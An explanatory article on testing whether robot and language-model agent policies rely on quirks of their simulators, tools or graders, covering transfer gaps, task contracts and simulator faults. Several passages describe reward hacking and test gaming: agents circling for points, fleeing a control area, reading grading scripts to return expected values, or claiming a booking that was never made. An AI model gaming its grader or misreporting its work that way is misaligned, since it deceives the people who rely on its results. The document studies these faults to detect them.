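# How to tell whether a learned policy depends on quirks of its simulator, tools or grader

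## What it means for a policy to depend on its training environment's implementation

Robot controllers and language-model agents do most of their learning inside software, such as a simulated room for the robot, or imitation websites and a grading program for the language model. A system trained this way can score well by relying on quirks of that software, then fail when the same task runs on other software or on a physical machine. To check for this, engineers change the software, keep the task fixed and measure again. One of the clearest early examples involved a chip rather than a simulator.

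### A circuit that depended on its chip

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* described a circuit that a search program had designed on real hardware. The hardware was a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the 64 by 64 grid. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock or external timing parts, although the tones' periods were roughly 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal takes to cross a cell.

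The search program was a genetic algorithm that kept 50 candidate configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best configuration passed unchanged into the next generation, and the rest came from higher-scoring parents with random mutations. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

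Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. A program froze one cell's output at a constant value, scored the circuit again, kept the freeze if the score held, and moved on to another cell. This left 32 cells that he could not freeze without making the circuit perform worse. Some of these had no path to the circuit's output, either through wires or through other cells, yet freezing one such cell severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that neighbouring cells were interacting through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears on a logic diagram.

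Thompson asked whether the configuration would still work on another chip of the same model, with slightly different delays and capacitances, and ran a milder test on a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit from the same final population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and a further 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

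The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C, the output for the 10-kilohertz tone began to drop to 0 volts a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C, the output for the 1-kilohertz tone began to jump to 5 volts. The circuit's only time reference was the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

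These losses are modest. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) report much larger ones in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. They evolved an oscillator on a newer chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. A simple hand-built oscillator ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 megahertz on all four chips they tried, so ordinary variation between chips did not stop a conventional design from working. But the evolved oscillator was unsteady even on its original chip, so some of its fragility may have been unrelated to the move.

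Thompson wanted to see what a search could do with physical behaviour that human designers suppress, so he did not regard his circuit's use of the silicon as a defect. For circuits that had to work elsewhere, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures. Dependence on one piece of equipment does no harm while the circuit stays on that equipment, but it matters for most robot controllers and language-model agents because their developers train them in one place to use them in another.

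### Policies, simulators, harnesses and graders

A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A robot's observations might be camera images and joint angles, and its actions might be motor commands. A language-model agent is a text-generating model that can also operate software. Its observation is its input text, and its action is the text it produces next, often a command to a tool.

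*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The system acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a home robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Practising on real mugs would be slow and expensive, so developers often use a *simulator*, a program that takes each action and computes what the robot would sense next. A simulator contains only the physics and rules its programmers wrote. Unless the code prevents it, a simulated robot can do things a person would never think of doing, such as walking through a wall.

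A language model is a neural network first trained to continue text from an enormous collection. *Fine-tuning* is any further training that adapts the network to particular work. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good behaviour supplied by developers. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and learns from their scores. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that the model usually gets a task and a set of permitted actions, such as running code or clicking buttons, and a scoring program rates each attempt. Many of the practice environments are copies of commercial products, such as Excel or an Airbnb site with listings and filters. One researcher at an AI lab complained to them that many such copies are too buggy to be useful.

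A language model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that builds its context (the text the model sees), runs its tool calls and decides when to stop. The *tool interface* consists of the tools' names, descriptions, argument formats and order, as presented to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A good score therefore reflects both, and the model may contribute less to it when someone replaces the harness or just renames the tools.

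The *grader* is the program that decides whether an output counts as correct; many papers call it a verifier. It may run tests on code, compare a spreadsheet with a reference copy or use a second language model to judge the output. What it rewards depends on which evidence it checks. In an example from Anthropic, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked" at the end of its work. The real outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation, but a grader that checks only the message will reward the agent even if there is no reservation.

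The *training substrate* consists of the simulator, tool interface, harness and grader. To tell whether a policy depends on its substrate, we first need a *task contract*, which defines the task through a written list of what every valid implementation must keep the same. An *implementation artifact* is a property of one implementation that the contract does not require. A policy shows *artifact dependence* when its success relies on such a property and disappears without it. For Thompson's circuit, the contract would include the two tones, the two voltages and the ban on clocks, but not the coupling between adjacent cells in one corner of one chip.

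A policy can use an artifact without depending on it. For example, a robot might take a shortcut that exists only in its simulator, but still reach its goal by a longer route when the shortcut is closed.

### The transfer gap

Call the implementation in which a policy was trained M0, and let M1 be another implementation that satisfies the same task contract. Write J(policy, M) for the policy's average score over many attempts in implementation M. Then

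transfer gap = J(policy, M0) − J(policy, M1).

Thompson's best circuit had a gap of about 7% when it moved to the new region. The other circuit from that population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, so its gap was at most 0.1%, because no circuit could score above perfect in the old one. Both circuits came from the same search on the same silicon, so the gap depends on the particular policy as well as on the two implementations.

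For robots trained in simulation, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) draws a related distinction between the "reality gap", which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, and the "performance gap", which is the difference in one policy's expected score between them. A simulator can have many errors that never affect a given policy, or be nearly perfect except for a single error on which the policy's whole success depends. For the same reason, the paper treats exact replication of the real world as neither achievable nor necessary for successful transfer.

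That performance gap is an absolute difference, whereas the transfer gap keeps its sign. A negative transfer gap means the policy did better in the unfamiliar implementation, M1, perhaps because M1 is easier. If M1 is instead harder for every policy, a positive gap is weak evidence that the policy relies on artifacts. Testers estimate that extra difficulty with a reference policy that never trained in M0.

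### Three faults that produce the same high score

A policy that hasn't learned the intended task can still earn a high score for reasons unrelated to implementation artifacts. An invented example helps distinguish these reasons from dependence on artifacts.

A simulated warehouse robot must push the red crate, one of five crates in a room, onto a pad and leave it there. Under the contract, the robot receives a list of the crates' positions and colours, in no specified order. M0 happens to create the red crate first, so the red crate always comes first in the list. In M1, which another team wrote from the same contract, the order is random. The robot trains in 20 rooms. The reward rule, which is part of the contract, gives 100 points as soon as the red crate touches the pad. Whoever wrote the rule forgot to require that the crate stay there.

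Four different policies could come out of this training with an average of 95 points:

| What the policy does | M0, training rooms | M0, new rooms | M1, training rooms | Runs in M0's training rooms that end with the red crate on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the red crate by colour, pushes it onto the pad and stops | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95% |
| Pushes the red crate across the pad and out the other side | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0% |
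| Pushes whichever crate heads the list | 95 | 95 | 19 | 95% |
| Recognises each of the 20 rooms and repeats a memorised route | 95 | 10 | 95 | 95% |

Pushing the crate across the pad exploits a *reward flaw*. A faithful rebuild copies the reward rule along with the rest of the contract, so the trick earns as much reward in M1 as in M0 and the transfer gap is zero. Measuring what the designers wanted, here the crate's final position, exposes the flaw. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

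The policy that pushes the first crate on the list depends on an implementation artifact. Testing the policy in new M0 rooms does not reveal this, because the red crate is first on the list there too. In M1 the red crate is first only one time in five, and the policy's score falls to 19, a transfer gap of 76 points.

A policy that memorises routes is *overfitting to instances*. It has learned particular rooms and fails in new ones, even when the software is unchanged. The table slightly oversimplifies this case. In a simulator with continuous motion, a memorised route could easily fail in M1 too, because tiny timing differences add up along the way. A low score in M1 is easier to interpret if the policy has already passed a test on new rooms in M0.

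All of these faults have well-known real examples. Dharna and colleagues retell one from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the reward was the game's own score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It averaged 20 percent more points than human players without finishing the race, and it would score just as well in a perfect copy of the game.

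Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game, and the agent's policy used an artifact of that network. In some runs, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, certain movements made it disappear. These movements have no such effect in the real game. Researchers have found subtler artifacts in conventional simulators, such as the wall sliding that helped robots navigate in the indoor simulator Habitat. A policy can also overfit to its training environment. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a driving agent that trains only in mountains and may drive arbitrarily badly on flat ground.

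The distinction between reward flaws and environment flaws predates current systems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, has one category for misspecified fitness functions, the evolutionary equivalent of a reward, and another for evolutionary searches that found unknown bugs in software or hardware.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical form of the score in which the two kinds of flaw occupy different places. J is a sum over every situation s and action a:

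J(policy, M) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a).

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s. F(s, a) measures how often the policy does so when it runs in M, with later occasions counting for less. A badly written reward is an error in R. A quirk in the simulated physics changes F but not R, because it changes which situations the policy can reach. Overfitting arises because training averages over a small sample of starting situations.

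The separation is not complete. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever two policies rank in opposite orders under two versions of the physics, one can construct a second reward function that reverses their ranking under the original physics. Any such disagreement between simulators can therefore be described equivalently as a disagreement about rewards. But some disagreements about rewards have no counterpart in the physics.

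The same ambiguity arises when developers fix a problem. In early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently. The researchers changed the boundary logic, and so treated the problem as a fault in the environment. Dharna and colleagues observe that if the researchers had instead subtracted points for leaving the area, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward. The classification depends on the task contract. If the contract requires the trained agents to do the fighting, the handover to the built-in player is an implementation artifact.

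### Why the training score cannot separate them

In the StarCraft experiments, rewards rose steadily, and the researchers took this as a sign that the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the agents' behavior, they found that the agents were leaving the control area, which was far easier to learn than coordinating a squad in battle. The training algorithm could not detect the problem because it uses only observations, actions and rewards, and none of these shows whether a reward came from the task or from a quirk of the software. If two policies earn the same reward, the algorithm does not favor the one its designers intended, and it may well reach the other one first if that one is easier to learn.

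Developers know that reinforcement learning can converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns of this danger. One person whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that in a sound environment, "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." The reward itself cannot show that an environment meets this requirement.

A longer evaluation does not help either, because ten thousand more runs in M0 will narrow the estimate of J(policy, M0) to within a fraction of a point but leave J(policy, M1) as uncertain as before. Even a carefully built simulator may be exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that if policies may change their behaviour over time, and two versions of the physics do not put all policies in the same order, then some policy scores strictly higher than another in one version and strictly lower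 in the other. The only exceptions are degenerate cases in which every policy scores the same. Experiments are needed to find out whether training has produced a policy that looks better than another in M0 but is worse in M1.

Watching the agents was enough in StarCraft because the trick was visible, but it would not be enough in the warehouse. As long as the red crate is first in the list, a policy that looks for red and a policy that takes the first entry can push the same crate along the same path in every run, producing identical videos, logs and scores in M0. Shuffling the list makes the two policies head towards different crates in four out of five rooms.

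## Listing what must stay the same and what may change

Shuffling the crates was a fair test only because the warehouse contract did not specify the order of the list. If the list had to start with the red crate, a policy that takes the first entry would have been correct, and the shuffle would have violated the contract. The tester therefore starts by writing the task contract, then lists every artifact in the current implementation that the policy might depend on.

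Programmers have long had the same trouble with each other's code. *Software Engineering at Google* calls it Hyrum's Law: once an interface has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody relying on it, even if the contract doesn't guarantee it. The book's example is a hash-based set, a data structure that returns its elements in an arbitrary order. Programmers write code that relies on this order, and the code breaks when a new version of the library changes it. Some languages now randomise the order to keep programmers from relying on it. A robot policy is even more prone to this than a programmer, because it learns only from what the software does, not from the contract.

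### Sorting artifacts by where they enter

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*: a set of situations, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the chance of each next situation, and a reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, use this description to sort the differences between the place where a language-model agent trains and the place where it works. They borrow four headings from robotics, which *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) sets out:

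- *Observation*: what the policy receives, such as camera images, user requests or tool descriptions.
- *Action*: what the policy can do, and how its commands take effect.
- *Transition*: what happens next, such as a collision or a reply from a tool.
- *Reward*: how the software scores the result.

Liu and colleagues give an example that belongs under observation. Many tools accept argument values only in English, and most practice requests are also in English, so an agent that copies the user's words into the tool call does as well as one that works out which value the tool needs. When requests are in Chinese, copying fails. The error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to values in the wrong language, but these are total error rates, so they may also include requests that the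 models misunderstood.

The headings show a tester which piece of software to change. They also make gaps in a list easier to see. If a list has twenty entries about physics and none about observations, probably nobody has looked at the sensors. Starting situations have no heading of their own, so the tables below list them under transition.

### What to list for a simulator

A physics engine advances time in small steps. Its *integrator* is the formula that updates positions and speeds at each step, and its *contact solver* computes the forces between touching bodies. Newton, a physics engine for robotics, offers three integrators, two solvers and two shapes for the friction law. These settings alone give twelve combinations, and there is no reason to name any of them in a contract for a walking robot.

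Engines also model contact differently. In the standard approach, two bodies push on each other only when the gap between them is exactly zero. MuJoCo, another widely used engine, drops this condition, partly to make automatic optimisation easier, according to its documentation. Collision settings can also change without notice when a model moves between programs. For example, MuJoCo has a setting that delays contact forces until two bodies overlap by a chosen amount. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains that Newton reads this value from a robot's model file but always passes zero to the MuJoCo solver. Engineers have to find such differences before they can align two engines.

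Other entries concern the code around the physics. In the one-legged Hopper from Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of practice environments, each action lasts four physics steps, so the interval between decisions depends on both the length of a step and the number of steps per action. By default, an attempt ends when certain readings leave the range from −100 to 100. No such rule stops a physical robot, and a policy trained under it has never had to recover from readings outside that range. Resets also belong on the list. According to the *Gymnasium Release Notes*, version 1.0 changed the code that runs many copies of an environment at once, and version 1.1 added support for the earlier way of restarting finished copies because some users needed it. The last entry is determinism. If every attempt starts identically and the physics has no randomness, a policy can replay one fixed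 sequence of motor commands and ignore its sensors.

A single artifact can belong under two headings, as a fault in Gymnasium's four-legged Ant did by affecting both the observations and the reward. With some versions of the software that connects Ant to MuJoCo, the contact forces were always zero. JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran 10 million steps of random actions and saw only zeros in the 84 observation entries that should have held those forces. Ant's reward also includes a penalty for contact, which the fault removed, and users complained in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the reward differed between MuJoCo versions. The zero observations can cause further trouble later, because gradient-based training does not adjust a network's weights on an input that is always zero, so those weights typically keep their random starting values. When the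 policy moves to a working version, the contact forces in those 84 entries pass through the random weights.

### What to list for tools, harnesses and graders

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides much of this list for language-model agents. OpenAI's interface accepts tool names of at most 64 characters, containing only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, while Google's Gemini rejects several keywords in the description of a tool's arguments. Developers therefore often have to present the same tool differently to different models. When a model writes its tool call as ordinary text, the harness has to parse it. A strict parser counts a call with a stray comma as a failure, while a permissive one repairs the call and continues.

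The instructions around the task vary even more. One harness that Zhu and colleagues examined specifies an output format in about 200 words, while another uses about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a planning procedure. Some harnesses present past actions, results and errors as separate fields, and others combine them into one chat history. When the history grows too long, one harness deletes the oldest messages and another summarises them. The order of the tools and the wording of error messages also vary.

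*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers 22 ready-made changes to tools and requests, most of them based on faults that users of agent software had reported. A tester has to check each change against the contract before using it. Rewording a tool's description without changing its meaning is safe under almost any contract, but giving the correct tool a misleading description breaks a contract that requires truthful ones. Across 21 models, accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points when only wording or spelling changed, but by about 40 when information about cost, speed or purpose was misleading. The largest drops came from changes that many contracts would forbid, so by themselves they are poor evidence of artifact dependence. The paper classes misleading information as a change to the reward because it concerns which tool is the better choice. But the agent reads that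 information as part of its input, and the grader stays the same, so testers will find the code they need to change more easily if they class it as a change to the observation.

The entries for a grader depend on how it checks success. Zhu and colleagues list three methods. A grader that compares text with a stored answer may reject a correct answer in another format, so its output parsing is an artifact. A grader that expects a particular sequence of tool calls rewards only one route, though the contract may allow several. A grader that inspects the final state of a database avoids both problems, but it may look for a record by an identifier that only the original solution would produce. Test files belong on the list whenever the agent can open them, since it can then write code that only returns the expected values. Fuzzing the grader, or feeding it many slightly altered answers, can reveal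 conventions missing from the list.

### A robot contract

Suppose a four-legged robot has to walk across a room. The numbers are invented, but most of the artifacts follow the simulator conventions above.

| Line | The contract requires | The current simulator also happens to | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cross a line 5 metres away within 20 seconds, upright | Pay 1 point for every time step spent upright | Reward |
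| Sensors | Joint angles, body tilt and foot forces, with noise up to a stated limit | Supply noiseless readings, with foot forces stuck at zero | Observation |
| Commands | 50 motor commands a second, each taking effect within 20 milliseconds | Apply every command instantly | Action |
| Floor | Level, with a friction coefficient between 0.6 and 0.9 | Use exactly 0.8 and a pyramidal friction law | Transition |
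| Contact | No foot sinks more than 1 millimetre into the floor | Use one particular solver, integrator and time step | Transition |
| Start | Standing anywhere in a marked area | Start every attempt from one spot in one pose | Transition |
| End | The body touches the floor, or time runs out | Stop when any joint reading leaves a fixed range | Transition |

The goal line is in metres and seconds because reward can depend on how often the policy acts. The Farama Foundation's Ant earns 1 point for each time step in which it stays healthy. If someone halves the interval between decisions, the same 20 seconds of walking earn twice as many of these points. A transfer gap measured in reward would then partly reflect the change in interval.

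The floor line gives a range of friction values because a single value would make the simulator's 0.8 a requirement. With the range, a tester may try 0.65 but not 0.1, which would be a different task. Choosing the width takes judgement. Testers have nothing to test if the contract copies every property of the simulator, but if it permits an icy floor, they will blame the policy for failures that no controller could avoid.

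The last line depends on why the developers chose the limit. If joints break outside the range, stopping there is part of the task and belongs in the contract. If the developers only wanted to save computing time on hopeless attempts, the limit is an artifact.

### An agent contract

Now suppose that a language-model agent has to move an airline customer to the cheapest flight on the following day.

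| Line | The contract requires | The current implementation also happens to | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The customer ends with one booking, on the right flight, and no other record changes | Accept only the booking number from the reference solution | Reward |
| Request | English or Chinese, with cities named in any ordinary way | Use English and the airport codes that the tools expect | Observation |
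| Tools | Search, book and cancel, with truthful descriptions of arguments and effects | List the tools in the order in which the task needs them | Observation |
| Calls | Any valid call in the format that the harness documents | Reject a valid call if its arguments come in an unusual order | Action |
| Search | Return every available flight with its price | Put the cheapest flight first | Transition |
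| Errors | A failed call changes nothing and returns a reason | Name the exact argument to correct | Transition |
| Start | Any consistent set of flights and bookings | Restore the same database every time | Transition |
| Grading | Check the final database | Leave the checking script where the agent can read it | Observation |

The search line has the same fault as the red crate, since an agent can book the first result without comparing prices. Without the words "no other record changes" in the goal line, an agent could cancel another passenger's seat to free a place on the cheapest flight, and every faithful implementation would reward it for doing so.

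Zhu and colleagues would add that each tool should declare its side effects, and that the environment should have a fixed version and return to a known state on command. Otherwise the task can change between two measurements. Researchers who re-examined BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the live web, found that many of its original answers had changed or become inaccessible.

### When a convention may count as part of the task

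Some agents will only ever run in one harness, such as a coding agent that a company trains for its own product, with that product's tool names and message format. Zhu and colleagues say that testers comparing language models should hold the harness fixed and neutral, but that the makers of a finished product are free to fit the model and the harness to each other. Google's engineers similarly accept relying on hash ordering in short-lived code whose hardware, language and data structures will not change.

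The company can therefore add its tool names and message format to the contract. An agent that relies on them then meets the requirements, and a poor score under other names is not a product defect. However, software that lasts for years rarely stays the same. Google's engineers expect most of a program's dependencies to change over a decade, and Gymnasium's resets changed in a single release. The company must keep each convention in the contract unchanged or retrain the agent when it changes. It can also add only what will be present when customers use the product. This includes the tool names but not the training grader, so a habit that only raises the grader's score is worth nothing to customers.

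Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, separate research that tries to *solve* a simulator, by finding the best policy for that program, from research that uses it as a *proxy* for learning in the world. A researcher with the first aim may run a thousand copies at once, restart from any situation, discard failed attempts and report only the best policy found. A researcher with the second aim should give the algorithm one copy and no such restarts, and count every reward during learning, because nobody can copy a real water-treatment plant or undo a harmful dose of chemicals.

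Solving the simulator can be a worthwhile aim in itself. AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system, treated matrix multiplication as a game and settled whether a well-known method for 4 by 4 matrices was the best possible. Researchers with this aim lose performance if they avoid features that only a simulator offers, such as restarting from any position. When Vandergrift and colleagues let a standard algorithm restart from random positions early in training on Mountain Car, a small driving problem, it ended with a better policy than it did without restarts. But when the simulator stands in for a real system, such as a data centre, results that rely on these features can mislead anyone who has to learn in the real one. For example, PQN, an algorithm that looked fast with 128 copies of a simple game, was much slower with one.

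They argue that a paper's aim is not always obvious from its context, using the example of Dreamer, a system that learned to play Minecraft. Dreamer builds its own model of the game, which would make little sense if the aim were only to solve Minecraft, because Dreamer could plan with the game itself. But it also trains in 64 copies of the game, which no real deployment could offer.

Vandergrift and colleagues write about learning algorithms and set aside the case of training a policy in a simulator for use on a robot, but declaring the aim also helps with the contract for a finished policy. In Go, the program's rules are the task, so a strange winning move is a discovery. Their wastewater plant example is less clear-cut. An engineer solves a simulation of a planned plant to judge its design, and learns nothing about the plant from a controller that exploits an error in the integrator. Even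 when the simulator is the target, relying on its quirks is acceptable only if nobody will use the simulation to draw conclusions about something else.

### When two simulators rank policies in opposite orders

Where conclusions do have to carry over, the most harmful simulator errors are those that change which policy looks better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition on this. Take two transition rules, M0 and M1, with the same reward and the same starting situations. They are *exploitable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that

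J(A, M0) > J(B, M0) and J(B, M1) > J(A, M1).

The definition depends on the order of the scores, not the size of the errors. A simulator that overstates every score by 30 points is safe by this definition because the order stays the same. A simulator that is accurate to within a point may still be unsafe, because small errors can reverse the order of close scores.

This example, adapted from one of the paper's proofs, shows how a small error can reverse which policy scores higher. A robot earns 1 point for each moment it is upright, and once it falls it stays down. Each moment counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Policy A takes short steps and policy B takes long ones. In M0, short steps never cause a fall and long steps cause one 10% of the time. In M1, these risks are swapped. A robot that never falls scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. With a 10% risk, the chance of still being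 upright is also multiplied by 0.9 at each moment, so the score is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 5.26.

| | M0 | M1 | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, short steps | 10.00 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| B, long steps | 5.26 | 10.00 | −4.74 |

Training in M0 favours A, which is the worse choice in M1, even though the probability of any single step's outcome differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two versions.

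The paper proves that, under broad conditions, such reversals are unavoidable even among policies whose rule stays fixed over time. The number of situations and actions must be finite, every situation must be reachable, and there must be at least two actions. As before, neither version may give all policies the same score, and the two must not rank them identically. The set of policies must also contain at least one policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. Under these conditions, some pair of policies in the set is ranked in opposite orders by the two versions. This holds even if the set contains only policies close to the best score, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation.

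The proof is based on how small adjustments to a policy change its scores in M0 and M1. If some adjustment raises the score in M0 and lowers it in M1, the policies before and after the adjustment form a reversed pair. If no adjustment does this, the two scores always rise and fall together, so M0 and M1 must rank all policies the same way, which the assumptions rule out.

A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also asks when reversals larger than a chosen size ε are impossible. Let δ be the largest difference between the two versions in the probability of any outcome of a single step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Weighting each later step by a factor γ gives an effective planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps in the example. No pair of policies can differ by more than ε in opposite directions as long as the horizon is at most

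H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, H is about 4.2 steps. Cutting the error to δ = 0.01 raises H only to 11 steps. With the same 1% error and a horizon of 100 steps, two policies can differ by almost 50 points out of a possible 100, in opposite directions.

These are worst cases, and the theorem does not show that training will find a reversed pair. It also does not cover the common situation where a developer compares a handful of saved policies. Such a finite set may or may not contain a reversal, and the paper leaves open which conditions would rule one out. The proof also excludes robots with continuous positions and agents that see only part of their situation. Within the inventory, the theorem applies to entries under transition, and the paper recovers a matching result for pairs of reward functions. The paper has no such result for a renamed tool or a missing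 sensor reading, which change what the policy receives.

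## Testing inside the original simulator

A developer with only one simulator can still test whether a policy depends on its quirks. They can check recordings of earlier runs for events that physics does not allow, and in most simulators they can change the settings one at a time. These tests take little effort, but they miss any quirk that stays the same in every run.

### Warning signs in recorded runs

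Energy that a simulator wrongly adds to an object is one of the easiest faults to measure. An object that falls a distance h from rest cannot exceed a speed of √(2gh), where g is gravitational acceleration, so a can that drops 20 centimetres should reach no more than about 2 metres per second. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SimuGuard, a program that records every physics step of a robot benchmark and makes this comparison. In one recording, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single step of 4 milliseconds, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can would have to fall about 25 metres to reach that speed under gravity. It flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

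SimuGuard flags an object if it has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds and its velocity then changes by at least 0.35 metres per second in one physics step. It discards the event if the object moves at less than 1.5 times its free-fall speed or less than 1.5 times the speed of whatever the robot was pushing against it. People then check the remaining clips. Video alone would not be enough, because the jolt lasts one physics step and falls between two camera frames.

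Bodies that pass through each other are another warning sign. In the can's case, NVIDIA's PhysX physics engine wrongly reported that the can was inside the basket wall and pushed the two apart within one step. The typical reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres, and clearing that distance in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. The engine's collision code mishandled very small triangles in thin walls, and the pieces it reported as overlapping were typically 15 millimetres apart. A tester who finds a deep overlap in a log should check it against the recorded positions.

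Some simulator faults show up before the policy acts. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (Pham, 2026) proposes loading each object and leaving it alone. The object should drift by no more than 1 millimetre and turn by no more than 0.01 radians. A joint is oscillating by itself if it reverses direction at least three times while swinging through more than 0.05 radians. Once the robot moves, a tester can look for parts that move before the gripper reaches them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two other signs, rapid force pulses from numerical jitter and contacts that stick when they should slide. SimuGuard found sticking in the benchmark RoboLab, where objects clung to an open gripper.

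A result can also be too good to be possible. Suppose the warehouse robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second and must push the red crate 6 metres. No delivery can take less than 6 seconds, so a 4-second delivery means the simulator broke a limit in the contract.

Many tasks have no such limit, so an extraordinary score is only a reason to inspect the run. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolutionary search to train networks on Atari video games, including Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. One network completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly 1 million. The researchers did not know why. Two other training runs using the same method ended with average scores of about 5,000 and 17,000.

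The agent also found a strange strategy in Q\*bert that needed no bug. It waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. Killing the enemy earned enough points to regain the lost life, so the agent could repeat the trick indefinitely. This is a reward flaw, like the one behind the endless circling in CoastRunners.

A warning sign shows that the simulator misbehaved, but the policy may not have gained from it. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on five tasks with thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures included an unexplained jolt. Another 19 runs with a jolt succeeded, and in some of them the can flew up and landed back in the basket. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. On the can task, the script failed from 22 starting positions, and 16 of those runs included an ejection. A fixed script cannot have learned to exploit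 the engine, so here the quirk mostly made the policies fail runs they would otherwise have passed.

### A perfect score on faulty cabinets

A policy can also learn to work around a fault, and the problem may not show in its success rate. Pham studied nine articulated objects, such as laptops, suitcases and cabinets, whose parts move on hinges or slides. Each object came in four versions with the same task but different physical properties, such as mass and joint damping. Experts specified these properties by hand for one version, a vision-language model estimated them for two others, and Pham's method corrected them for the fourth using feedback from a simulator. Pham trained a simulated arm on each version, using 4,096 parallel copies for 3,000 rounds of training.

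On most objects the faulty versions were easy to spot because policies could not learn to use them. Average success was 97.5% on Pham's corrected versions but only 11.1% on the expert versions. The cabinet was an exception, and policies reached 100% success on all four versions. Pham watched the runs and saw that the drawers in several of the uncorrected cabinets rebounded or oscillated after contact, and that the policies had learned to push them repeatedly until they stayed shut.

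These policies had clearly adapted to a faulty simulator, but they may not be artifact-dependent, because repeated pushing might also close a drawer that works properly. A tester could find out by running the same policies, without further training, on the corrected cabinet. The study does show why a tester should record how a policy succeeds. Counting the pushes per closed drawer would have revealed the fault, but the success rate did not reveal it.

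### Why the best training score is optimistic

Developers often train a policy across many simulators with randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients and delays, so that it cannot rely on one exact value. The training score can still overstate how well the policy would do in other simulators, because developers can only draw a finite number, and the policy that scores best may do so partly because it fits those particular simulators. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*.

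An invented example shows how the bias arises. Floors are slippery or rough with equal probability. A careful policy scores 80 on both. One specialist scores 100 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, and another does the reverse, so each averages 50 over all floors. The best possible average is therefore 80. Suppose a developer draws a few floors and keeps whichever policy scores highest on them.

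| Floors drawn | Average winning score on those floors | Average true score of the winner | Simulation optimization bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 65 | 10 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 76.25 | 2.5 |

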